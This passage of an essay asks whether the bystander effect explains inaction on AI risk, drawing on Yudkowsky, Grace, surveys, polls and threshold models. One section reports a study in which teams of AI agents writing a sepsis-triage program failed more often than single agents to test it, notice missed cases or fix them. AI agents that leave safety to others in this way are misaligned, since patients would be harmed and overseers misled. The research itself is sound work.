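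A pandemic caused with the help of AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but according to the post, people probably would not attribute it to AI or turn against AI development because of it. Investigators might never establish that AI was involved, given that they still dispute the origin of COVID-19. Even if they did, governments might conclude that they needed more AI to help prepare for the next pandemic.

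An ordinary fire alarm would do badly by these standards for a warning shot. It hurts nobody, and people who have practised a drill already know what it means. The alarm depends on that shared understanding, whereas a warning shot has to upset people's expectations.

Yudkowsky himself has since blurred the two ideas. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe warning shots as major events "that raise more alarm about AI", and end by telling readers not to wait for a clear alarm. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same supplement, uses "warning shot", "alarm bell" and "blaring siren" in turn for what people shouldn't wait for. Neither piece mentions the smoke study or common knowledge.

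The advice is the same as in 2017, but most of the reasons are different. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI too weak to cause a catastrophe will also be weak enough for people to dismiss. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the real problem was misuse, and that they should hurry to build a better defence. Even a clear shock may change little. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory, and that this possibility alone should have ended the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, yet such research continued largely unhindered. These arguments are about politics and institutions, and the smoke study would add little to them, because a government can receive an unmistakable warning and still respond badly.

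The Lemoine effect is closer to the psychology of the 2017 essay. Yudkowsky and Soares name it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. In their view, the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early. Others dismiss it, correctly given the technology of the day, and the same concern is then hard to raise again even when the technology has improved. This is something like a fire alarm in reverse, since people learn from the first episode that the concern looks silly. "Every" is surely too strong, and they offer examples rather than a systematic count. The smoke study can't help test the idea, because nobody in the waiting room had already been embarrassed by raising a false alarm.

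If they are right, Bensinger's advice to speak up carries a risk he does not discuss. The person who speaks first may free others to speak, but if he does it too early, he may make the next warning easier to ignore.

Yudkowsky and Soares also briefly describe diffusion of responsibility in the supplement, without naming it. They say they wrote the book to raise an alarm, but worry that a reader might decide that, now people have been warned, things may turn out fine without his doing anything. The alarm in the 2017 essay gets everyone out of the building, whereas an alarm about AI might leave each listener assuming that somebody else is dealing with it.

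Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss embarrassment in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. They recall that people who talked seriously in 2015 about superintelligence destroying the world got "the sort of puzzled look that many humans fear worse than death". But they guess that some AI executives and researchers acknowledged the danger because dismissing it would have made them look stupid to some of their friends. So fear of looking foolish can make people voice a worry or hide it, depending on who is listening, but the argument from the smoke study relies only on people hiding their worry.

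### Lists of biases in academic work

Zoé Roy-Stang and Jim Davies of Carleton University set out to extend Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). They took biases from several existing lists, including his, and dropped those they found less well supported or not clearly connected to AI safety. For each remaining bias, they describe how it might affect developers, policymakers or the public, what might reduce it, and how researchers could test whether it works as they predict.

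Most of the evidence shows that people in general have these biases, and the link to AI usually rests on a plausible example. People commonly judge a detailed claim to be more likely than a broader claim that includes it, and in one replication 58% of participants made this mistake. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that a policymaker might similarly think AGI is more likely to be developed by a particular company than to be developed at all, and so aim regulation at that company. They propose a study to test whether people reason this way about AI.

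Anyone who applies the bystander effect to AI has to generalize from students in a waiting room to researchers and officials. Yudkowsky said in 2006 that the psychology of existential risk needed its own experiments. Nearly two decades later, many of them still had not been done, and Roy-Stang and Davies proposed them.

They are more even-handed than writers who use the smoke study, because they consider errors in both directions. Repeated headlines about doom could make people think AI is more dangerous than it is, and repeated assurances from companies could make them think it is safer than it is. Writers on AI risk use the bystander effect only to explain why people do too little.

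Their survey of remedies also gives some reason for caution about Yudkowsky's recollection that learning about the bystander effect weakens it. Knowing about a bias helps in some cases, but people who know about anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number they hear) remain susceptible to it. Consulting other people can also help. In the replication where 58% of participants made the mistake about detailed claims, the rate was 34% among those who could consult one other person and 17% among those who could consult two. The students in the smoke study did worse in company, but they had little to go on except one another's faces, whereas a logic puzzle has an answer that one person can demonstrate to the others.

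### AI agents as bystanders

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the bystanders are AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The researchers gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders. They tested five versions of Anthropic's model Claude, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per version. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models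 and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing cases, or to try to fix it once they knew. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification.

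The experiment concerns how AI agents behave when they share work, and is not evidence about why people fail to act on AI risk. Srinivasan and colleagues connect their results to Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, in which diffusion of responsibility was the clearest explanation. Even that comparison is loose, because the project manager had given each coder a separate part of the program, so an agent that ignored a fault elsewhere was partly following instructions. The students in the smoke-filled room had not been given separate responsibilities for dealing with the smoke. Still, a group chat where agents could have raised concerns did not reliably close the gap, which is easier to explain if the agents left safety to others than if they misread one another's silence.

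## What other people's calm shows about AI danger

Someone who hears that AI may be dangerous, and then sees nearly everyone carrying on as usual, learns something about the danger, but how much depends on how those people would behave if the danger were real.

### What a calm face is worth

Suppose he first puts the chance of danger at 30%. Suppose any one person would look calm 50% of the time if there were danger and 90% of the time if there were none. He then sees two calm people who made up their minds independently.

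If there is danger, the chance that both look calm is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If there is none, it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

(0.3 × 0.25) ÷ (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.81) ≈ 0.12.

Seeing two calm people has lowered his estimate from 30% to about 12%. But if people look calm 90% of the time whether or not there is danger, his estimate should stay at 30%.

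Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay relies on something like the second case, in which worried people hide their worry, so other people's calm shows very little. But it's also possible that only some of the worried people hide it. In the first case, half of all people would be worried if there were danger, one in ten would be worried if there were none, and nobody hides their worry. The table keeps those figures but varies how many of the worried people hide their worry.

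| Worried people who hide it | Chance of looking calm if there is danger | Chance of looking calm if there is none | Estimate after seeing two calm people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Half | 75% | 95% | 21% |
| Four in five | 90% | 98% | 27% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Even if half of the worried people hide their worry, two calm faces should still lower the estimate from 30% to 21%. To dismiss the crowd's calm entirely on these grounds, a writer has to argue that nearly everyone who is worried about AI is hiding it.

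In this model, open worry is equally strong evidence of danger however many people hide theirs. Openly worried people are five times as common when there is danger as when there is none, so meeting one should raise the estimate of danger from 30% to about 68%. This assumes that people hide their worry equally often in both cases, and that the person who speaks up is fairly typical. Someone who is alarmed by every new technology would be alarmed by AI whether or not it was dangerous, so his alarm is much weaker evidence.

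It also matters whether the calm people have thought for themselves. If the others look calm only because the first person does, they add no evidence, and the estimate falls only to 19%, however many of them there are. Ten people who each considered the matter and stayed calm would bring it down to about 0.1%. The students in the groups of three could all see one another, and people with no view of their own on AI probably copy others in a similar way. Someone who has never thought about AI risk provides no evidence, since he would look calm whether or not the danger was real.

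The smoke study gives only half of the figures this calculation needs, because the smoke was always harmless. Nobody knows how many of the same groups would have sat through smoke from a real fire. If hardly any would have, a calm group is good evidence of safety, even though five of the eight groups stayed calm in the experiment. Grace (2021) suggests that participants in such experiments may be only partly fooled. If so, the experiments can't show that groups underreact, because there is never any real risk.

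### There was no fire

Writers who use the smoke study to explain inaction on AI compare AI to a fire, but there was no fire in the experiment. People who were alone quickly went to report a harmless vapour, while most of the groups stayed put and were right to do so. These results suit a sceptic about AI risk rather well. The comparison explains a failure to act only if one already believes, on other grounds, that AI is dangerous.

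Grace thinks the students who stayed deserve some benefit of the doubt because they were right. Perhaps lone people are the ones who err, by checking many things that don't need checking, and company steadies them. She doesn't know why humans would be like this but wouldn't find it very surprising. Latané and Darley considered a similar idea and rejected it, because company seemed to change what the students thought the smoke was rather than how much danger they felt able to bear. Grace is less sure that these can be separated, since wanting to be fearless might affect what a person thinks the smoke is.

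The students were right about the smoke, but that doesn't show they made a good decision. Reporting it took a minute. If a report is worth 100 when there is a fire and the bother of making it counts as 1, as in the earlier illustration, reporting makes sense whenever the chance of fire is above 1%, leaving embarrassment aside. On the figures used here, a student who first put the chance of fire at 30% would need to see seven independently calm people before he could reasonably stay in his chair. He saw only two, and their calm wasn't independent of his, because they were looking at him too.

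The same reply works for AI when the response takes equally little effort. Spending an afternoon on the arguments is sensible whether the chance of danger is 12% or 30%. For a measure that demands much more, that difference might well change the decision, so it matters more whether the crowd's calm is evidence of safety.

### Reasons to trust the group

Groups may also judge better because they have more information. In Grace's example, a person with a single piece of evidence that points to "doubtful" should often look for more. Three people whose evidence all points to "doubtful" already have some of that extra evidence between them, so they might reasonably do nothing. If so, the difference between lone students and groups needn't be a bias.

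This is a fairly weak defence of the students, because people can only pool information if they exchange some, and calm glances convey very little. It is a better defence of people who are calm about AI. Researchers publish papers, argue in public and answer one another's objections, sometimes for years. If a field remains calm after all that, its calm deserves more weight than the silence of three strangers with questionnaires. Grace guesses that society does much more about AI risk and climate change than people would if each had to think about the subject alone. She also points out that people often warn against "panics", which would be odd if groups always reacted too little.

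The 10% reporting rate in the confederate trials is the easiest result to explain as good sense, because two people who seem entirely at ease in a smoky room might know something about the building. Grace finds it unsurprising that a student would defer to them. She compares him to someone surrounded by actors who all claim to have thought about AGI and concluded that it is fine, and she sees nothing wrong with that person not making AGI a priority. A reader of *Bystander Apathy* similarly objected that inferring safety from other people's real confidence isn't a bias. The reader suggested that people can partly tell real confidence from the calm of someone still making up his mind, which would explain why students reported the smoke least often beside confederates. This is a good idea, but there were too few trials to show that it's right.

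The 10% figure is the most striking in the study, but it has the least to do with AI because the calm people in that condition were acting on the experimenters' instructions. The groups of three real subjects are a better comparison.

### An argument that fits every unpopular fear

Anyone with an unpopular fear can say that others would share it if they weren't embarrassed. Grace turns this into a template, "your relaxed attitude to X is partly due to uncalibrated avoidance of social shame", and invites readers to try it on soil loss, nanotechnology, chemicals in paint and spiders. She also tries it on the claim that Democratic elites drink the blood of children. The sentence sounds equally plausible each time. A person could accept that embarrassment affects their attitude in all these cases and still not know which of the dangers are real.

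The calculation above shows why the argument applies equally to plausible and absurd claims. If everybody is only pretending to be calm, anyone who relied on that calm should return to the estimate he had before he looked around. Someone who began at 30% goes from 12% back to 30%, which is a large change. If he gave the blood-drinking story one chance in a billion, he returns to one in a billion. The smoke study can't supply the starting estimate in either case. For AI, that has to come from evidence about AI, such as how capable the systems are, how they behave and how well people can control them.

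Yudkowsky's 2006 warning to find an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing his psychology applies here too. He wrote that every true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will seem to match at least one known psychological error, and asked, "if there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" His example is a novel about an asteroid strike that destroys civilization. A critic may be right to call the book hysterical, but anyone who wants to know how often asteroids hit the Earth has to study astronomy.

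He also worried that people would use this research only against their opponents. Someone who learns that experts are overconfident, and applies this to everyone but himself, ends up worse informed than before. People can make the same mistake when they judge crowds. Those who work on AI safety spend much of their time among others who are worried, and if many of them got their worry from a few persuasive writers, it is no more independent than other people's calm.

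The smoke study helps people weigh only one kind of evidence, the apparent calm of others, which they would otherwise tend to overrate. That can matter a good deal to someone who dismisses AI risk only because sensible people don't seem bothered by it, but it should matter very little to someone who has examined the arguments and found them poor.

### Fear of looking afraid, and its rivals

How far to discount people's calm depends on whether they are hiding anything. Grace's "fear shame" hypothesis is that people everywhere hold back from caution because they expect others to judge them fearful. She at first found it convincing because she recognised the feeling. During the COVID-19 pandemic she was embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator where nobody else did, even when wearing it had no other downside.

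On reflection, she noticed that many other acts feel much the same. One is wearing a cape in public, which nobody would take for a sign of fear. A friend told her that going without a mask among people wearing them is about as hard as wearing an oversized one. She also imagines people filling in a questionnaire while hundred-dollar bills fall past the window, and expects that getting up to collect the money would feel rather like getting up because of smoke.

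These examples suggest that people may dislike standing out in any way. Grace considers several versions of this idea. People may like doing what others are doing, or may hate to "make a scene", which she loosely describes as being responsible for turning something into a big deal. The most interesting version concerns status. People who are together usually decide together what to do, so a person who announces that he is leaving is implicitly asking the rest to follow. If nobody does, everyone sees that he has little status. *Bystander Apathy* suggests an early form of this idea, that others might see the first person to act as making "a dangerous bid for high status".

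Grace proposes a way to tell fear shame from the status explanation. A student could say, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this would make leaving harder if he was afraid of looking fearful, but easier if he was afraid of seeming to give orders, because it makes clear that nobody else has to follow. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier. That is only one person's intuition, but the experiment would be cheap to run.

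None of these explanations easily accounts for the companion experiment with the staged seizure, in which participants held back from helping even though the other supposed listeners couldn't see them. Grace admits it pains her to need two theories for such similar results.

All of these explanations predict that the students will stay in their chairs as the smoke comes in, but they make different predictions about AI. Fear shame predicts that people will always lean towards too little caution. A dislike of standing out predicts that they will lean towards whatever the people around them think, so a guest at a dinner of AI safety researchers might find it awkward to say that the risk is small. If the explanation is status, eminent people should find it easiest to speak first. Grace guesses that the pressures against showing fear are somewhat stronger overall, but that fear shame is probably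 "not a very natural category".

### What researchers believe about one another

A survey can test for pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they think and what they expect others to think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports such a survey, run in May and June 2022 with 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of the field would agree.

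| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

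On the two statements closest to AI risk, the researchers' average guess of how many colleagues agreed was almost exactly right. More than a third of them thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. The survey found a 30-point error in their guesses about scaling, so it could detect mistaken beliefs about colleagues, but it found no such error about danger. Researchers also underestimated by 16 points how many colleagues expected automation to cause a great upheaval. That error has the form of pluralistic ignorance, but an upheaval could be welcome, so expecting one doesn't necessarily mean seeing danger.

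Researchers already knew that AGI was controversial. Michael and colleagues also noted that, as a side effect of publishing the results, researchers could now know that their colleagues knew it too, which takes them some way towards common knowledge.

This is the most direct evidence on whether people misread one another about AI risk, and it counts against the comparison with the waiting room. But the 327 respondents were only about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were overrepresented. Respondents guessed in bands 20 points wide, and the average guess can be accurate even if many individuals guessed far too low or far too high. People can also call a catastrophe "plausible" without being worried about it. Most importantly, the survey predates ChatGPT, and much has changed since.

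People greatly underestimate how many of their compatriots would give money to fight climate change. A survey carried out with the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022 asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country. NLP researchers in 2022 did not show a similar misperception about AI.

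Other surveys suggest that much of the calm among researchers is sincere. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of the nearly 4,000 AI researchers surveyed were more concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI than with apocalyptic scenarios. But half of the researchers in the third survey by AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how that survey framed the question.

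The two findings are compatible, because a researcher may give a 5% probability of extinction when asked for a number and still not think of extinction when asked what concerns him. This is a simpler account of the mismatch that *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* found between researchers' survey answers and their public manner, since people who rarely think about a danger have little concern to hide.

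Sincere calm is a problem for anyone who relies on the smoke study, because it makes the crowd's reaction better evidence. If researchers look untroubled because they have considered the danger and think it small, their calm belongs in the top row of the first table, where two calm people lower the estimate to 12%. If they have hardly considered it, their calm is very weak evidence, but because they haven't paid attention, not because they fear looking foolish.

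### What the public says

Many members of the public tell pollsters that they are worried about AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September 2026, 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and only 11% were not concerned at all. When asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

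The exact percentages deserve some caution because answers depend on the question. "How concerned are you?" could mean "How likely do you think it is?" or "How bad would it be?", and almost anyone can be concerned in the second sense. That spring, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 American adults a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. "Concerned" was chosen by 47% and "cautious" by 54%.

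Some respondents may not have thought much about the subject before the poll. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have given both answers. Both could be true, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, but together they don't suggest a settled view.

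The worry is also a low priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and this group made up exactly a quarter of the sample.

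These voters differ from the students who stayed in the waiting room, who had rejected the idea of a fire. They are more like a student who says the building is probably burning and keeps filling in his questionnaire. Embarrassment can't easily explain this, because ranking the issue high in an anonymous poll is no more embarrassing than calling extinction likely. They may not believe their answer in the way they believe that prices are rising, or they may think they can't do anything about the danger.

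Polls don't settle whether people hide their worry from one another. People may tell a pollster things they wouldn't say at work, and each of the 73% in the Quinnipiac University survey might think their neighbours are untroubled. Pollsters would also have to ask people to guess what others think, as Michael and colleagues did with researchers. But people who follow the news are finding it harder to believe that they are alone in worrying.

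People also no longer seem to face the same social risk for showing worry. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in the United States were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In Grace's earlier account, people mostly mind criticism from their own side, so once a fear becomes a mark of belonging to one side, its members can express it freely and may even feel embarrassed not to. The figures fit that account, although liberals might also have changed their minds for other reasons, such as distrust of the government or AI companies. Either way, a general shame about fear would not explain why concern rose only among liberals.

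### Open warnings in 2026

Several prominent researchers have voiced their worry very publicly. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month. He judged current models low-risk. A colleague had resigned days earlier with his own warning, and the BBC, CBS and the Guardian were among the outlets that covered Hubinger's estimate, according to SmarterArticles.

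In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said at the same event that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Forbes Australia reported both remarks in its November 2026 article on the Hinton Lectures.

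Three such statements are weaker evidence than three worried faces in a room of three, because there are thousands of AI researchers and journalists report the most alarming things any of them say. On the figures used earlier, 1,000 frank researchers would include about 500 worried ones if there were danger and about 100 if there were none, so a newspaper could find three to quote in either case. The proportion of researchers who are worried is much better evidence than the existence of a few, however eminent. What the three know about AI, and the reasons they give, may be better evidence still.

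The statements are stronger evidence about whether people are hiding their worry. Well-known people have voiced theirs repeatedly and under their own names, without losing their standing. A researcher who is privately worried may still keep quiet, but with this much open disagreement in the field, everyone else's silence can hardly mislead him.

The status explanation holds up better than fear shame does. An audience can ignore Hinton without doing his standing much harm, but that may not be true for a junior engineer. Hubinger's job is to study how AI systems might go wrong, so his colleagues presumably expect him to talk about risk. Someone on a product team, or an official whose department is trying to attract AI investment, might find it much harder to bring up in a meeting. Hidden worry could therefore still be common inside particular companies and governments even if it is rare across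 the field.

A confidential survey could test this by asking staff at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) to estimate the danger and then guess their colleagues' typical estimate. If the guesses were well below the estimates, the comparison with the waiting room would fit that company after all.

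## What fire alarms do and how groups act without them

In "Beyond fire alarms", her 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Grace argues that people who hide their worry do not necessarily need an alarm before they can act. She tentatively accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, but doubts that alarms are usually what makes them act, even in fires. She thinks concern normally grows through new evidence, conversation, and a few people who speak early and put up with looking foolish. If she is right, people have options besides acting before they are convinced and waiting for a signal that will never come.

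### How an alarm might get people out

Yudkowsky's explanation is that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, but it isn't obvious what becomes common knowledge. It could be that the alarm is ringing, since a siren is much harder to miss than a wisp of smoke. It can hardly be that there is a fire, since Yudkowsky himself says alarms rarely mean one. Even if everyone knows the alarm is ringing, they must still judge how serious it is, and anyone who takes it very seriously can still look timid.

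A fire alarm might also work by making a small risk common knowledge. Suppose someone privately puts the chance of fire at 5%, but suspects his friends would think he was running from a chance of 0.01%. He might stay, yet leave if everyone knew that everyone put the chance at 1%. Grace agrees that this could work in principle, but doubts that it describes real alarms, because hardly anyone knows what probability of fire an alarm implies. Smoke is also a stronger signal than the theory allows. Others who have seen the smoke know why someone is leaving, and those who haven't have no reason to think he is frightened.

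She prefers the version in which an alarm makes it common knowledge that people should leave, so they don't have to judge the risk or decide how much risk justifies going outside. She still expects many of them to leave grumbling that there is no fire. If an alarm went off in her own house without any smoke, and she stood outside and called the fire brigade, she would expect to look silly and be joined by few others.

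She also points out that common knowledge is fragile. If people sometimes ignore alarms, and others know this, nobody who hears one can be certain that everyone regards leaving as normal. That is a good objection to strict common knowledge, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require it. In the earlier arithmetic, where the chance of fire is 5%, the benefit of leaving is 100 and the bother is 1, leaving is worthwhile as long as the embarrassment is below about 4.2. An alarm could therefore empty a building just by bringing the embarrassment below that level.

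Grace considers several other ways an alarm might work.

| Mechanism | Why people leave | Grace's view |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal evidence | They can point to the alarm instead of their own judgement | Plausible, and a bigger part than common knowledge |
| Authority | Staying would mean a quarrel with whoever is in charge | A big part |
| Prior commitment | They said beforehand that they would | Probably minor for fires, but common in thinking about AI |
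| Unpleasant noise | They can't stand the sound | Some part |
| Alerting people | They were asleep or elsewhere and hadn't noticed the fire | Probably the main function |

When Grace gets up because she smells smoke, people often think she is being foolish. If an alarm had gone off, she could get up to look around and seem reasonable. She compares this to "buying from IBM or hiring McKinsey", choices that nobody gets blamed for. Evidence can make acting look more reasonable to varying degrees, even if people don't all receive it at once. When she wrote, someone worried about AI could already point to the language model GPT-3, or to a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

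An excuse unrelated to evidence of a fire should also get people to leave. For example, a man whose frail mother insists on going outside at the first smell of smoke can go with her without seeming afraid. Grace predicts that free beer in the car park would have a similar effect.

Authority gives many people such an excuse. Grace has seen people obey alarms mostly in schools and student residences, where anyone who stays may have to argue with the university police or the fire brigade. Somebody in authority still has to be willing to be cautious first, but a dean who writes an evacuation rule months before any fire doesn't look frightened, and the officers who enforce it are also following orders.

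Authority also settles what to do. People who agree that something is wrong can still disagree about whether to investigate or jump out of the window. But authority doesn't make anyone better at judging danger. If a university occasionally set off an "AI alarm" and required all its researchers to work on AI risk for a while, the alarm would not be evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

Grace's guess that alarms mainly alert people who hadn't noticed the fire rests on thin evidence. She searched for stories of alarms saving lives, and found some about people who had been asleep or in another part of the building. She found none about people who had been too embarrassed to leave until the alarm sounded, though she admits that this would make a worse story. She also recalled statistics in which most people killed by fires had been awake, which fits her guess poorly, but some of the data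 conflicted and she couldn't find most of it again. If she is right, the nearest equivalent of a fire alarm for AI is ordinary news reporting, which reaches people who hadn't been thinking about the danger.

### What people do when an alarm rings

In a filmed rerun of the smoke study, an alarm sounds while the smoke comes in. The person sitting alone jumps up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stay where they are. One woman says afterwards that she was looking for "some sort of reaction from someone else" before she did anything. Grace checked with Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, who said that the participants were real but that the researchers never wrote up the experiment. He also recalled running trials with three naive participants, which the film leaves out, and said that people were always slower when they had company.

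The film shows that people can ignore an alarm, but it isn't a fair test of Yudkowsky's theory. He thinks an alarm works because each person knows that the others will accept their leaving. Actors who calmly ignore the alarm show that they don't think it is time to go. A fairer test would be to sound an alarm in a room of naive participants and compare them with similar groups who heard none. Abrams's recollection covers part of this, but without numbers.

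In a second film, people hear an alarm but see no smoke. They wait for someone to tell them what to do, and many grow more nervous. Quite a few seem to assume that somebody will come and lead them out if it matters. When a person in a vest tells them to go, they respond very quickly. This fits the authority explanation well. But participants in an experiment can reasonably expect the staff to look after them, so they may rely on authority more than they would elsewhere.

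Grace also collected a month of Twitter posts from people who were ignoring alarms, or watching others ignore them, in places including an airport, a hospital and several blocks of flats. People rarely post about an alarm when everyone leaves the building, so these posts can't show how common it is to ignore one. Some of the alarms may also have been drills.

The worst case she describes is the 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester. Ten people died, all in the restaurant, while everyone else escaped. Ed Galea, an expert on evacuation, said that customers who had paid for their meals could see and smell the smoke and hear the alarms, but thought they had time to finish eating. A witness remembered a newspaper account of a man who wanted to finish his meal despite the flames, so others had to drag him out.

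Grace isn't sure how well supported the social explanation is. According to a presentation she found, the alarm rang for four minutes and the dead lay close to the fire escape, so they may have tried to leave once it was too late. Embarrassment also isn't needed to explain why someone would finish a meal he had paid for. If Galea is right, the customers knew there was smoke but misjudged how much time they had. That is closer to Latané and Darley's explanation of the smoke study, in which students misread the danger, than to Yudkowsky's.

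These cases show that an alarm doesn't reliably empty a building. To find out how often alarms work, researchers would need counts from many real evacuations, including the uneventful ones that nobody films.

### How concern builds without an alarm

Grace thinks people who notice a possible fire usually decide what to do by talking it over gradually. One of them casually asks whether anyone can smell something. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke. Someone gets up to look, and a more worried person can then mention there is a lot of dry grass in the next room. Each person reveals a little more concern if the others responded well to the last remark.

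Groups can also move toward dismissing a possible danger. Grace was once standing with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They joked back and forth about bombs, then changed the subject. Grace stayed worried and quietly looked for information on her phone.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how to work out where such a process ends. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before he does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for him.

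Suppose ten people are sitting in a smoky room, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must leave before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 leaves unprompted, then the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until the room is empty. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still leave, but the other nine would stay because each would be waiting for at least two people to leave.

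The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nine of the ten people are the same, but an observer might easily conclude that the first group was alarmed and the second complacent. Macy and Evtushenko, who later revised the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

Small changes can also free the group that got stuck.

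| Change to the stuck group | Thresholds | Number who leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| A perfect alarm makes everyone willing to go first | All 0 | 10 |
| A weak alarm lowers each threshold above 0 by one | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |
| A second person becomes willing to leave unprompted | 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

Meeting in smaller groups helps if people respond to the share of their companions who have left. If the stuck ten are split into pairs, the person who leaves unprompted has only one companion, who will follow after seeing that everyone else in the room has gone. If the other eight can see these two people outside, those who were waiting for two will leave, and then so will the rest. Grace suggests breaking up an auditorium into a hundred rooms of five. If one person in ten would leave unprompted, about 41 of those rooms would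 contain at least one such person. People in the other rooms would still need to see others leaving.

The model clarifies the disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky. If the gaps between people's thresholds are small, one more outspoken researcher or a slightly better survey might start a large movement. But suppose one person will leave unprompted and the other nine will each wait until at least five people have left. Lowering those nine thresholds by one would not make anyone else leave, so the group would need something much closer to the alarm Yudkowsky describes. Nobody knows how such thresholds are distributed among AI researchers or government officials.

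The smoke study shows how often someone in a group acts first, but little about how many others follow, because Latané and Darley counted a group as having responded as soon as one member reported the smoke. A cascade of people following one another out can also empty a room where there is no fire.

In a large enough crowd, the people who have left may start to enjoy one another's company. Grace imagines them in the car park, feeling some disdain for those still inside. Newcomers can then choose between two groups, and joining the cautious one no longer takes much courage. She thinks this explains why so many people advertise their fears, which would be strange if showing fear were always shameful.

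### Whether escalation finishes in time

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this and still say the process is too slow. Grace partly agrees, writing that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". In a footnote, she says she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects they will agree to act too late.

Her examples don't remove this worry. She lists climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and COVID-19 among the dangers that people took seriously without any single alarm. The examples show that people can act without one, but not that they act soon enough, and few people would offer climate change or COVID-19 as a model of a timely response. The rarity of alarms isn't reassuring either, since it may only mean that people seldom go to the trouble of creating common knowledge about a danger, and suffer for it.

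Latané and Darley ended each trial after six minutes, so their study can't show whether the five silent groups would never have reported the smoke or might have reported it a minute later. Whether that difference matters depends on how fast the danger is growing. In a real fire, a report in the seventh minute could easily be too late. For AI, judging whether a delayed response would be too late requires forecasts that the smoke study can't provide.

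Yudkowsky and Grace also disagree about what people will learn before AGI exists. He expected the signs to remain arguable until then, while she expected the evidence and the discussion to keep developing. By late 2026 both had developed, and eminent researchers were warning openly and more of the public was worried. But the arguments have continued, so this doesn't refute his claim that no sign would end them.

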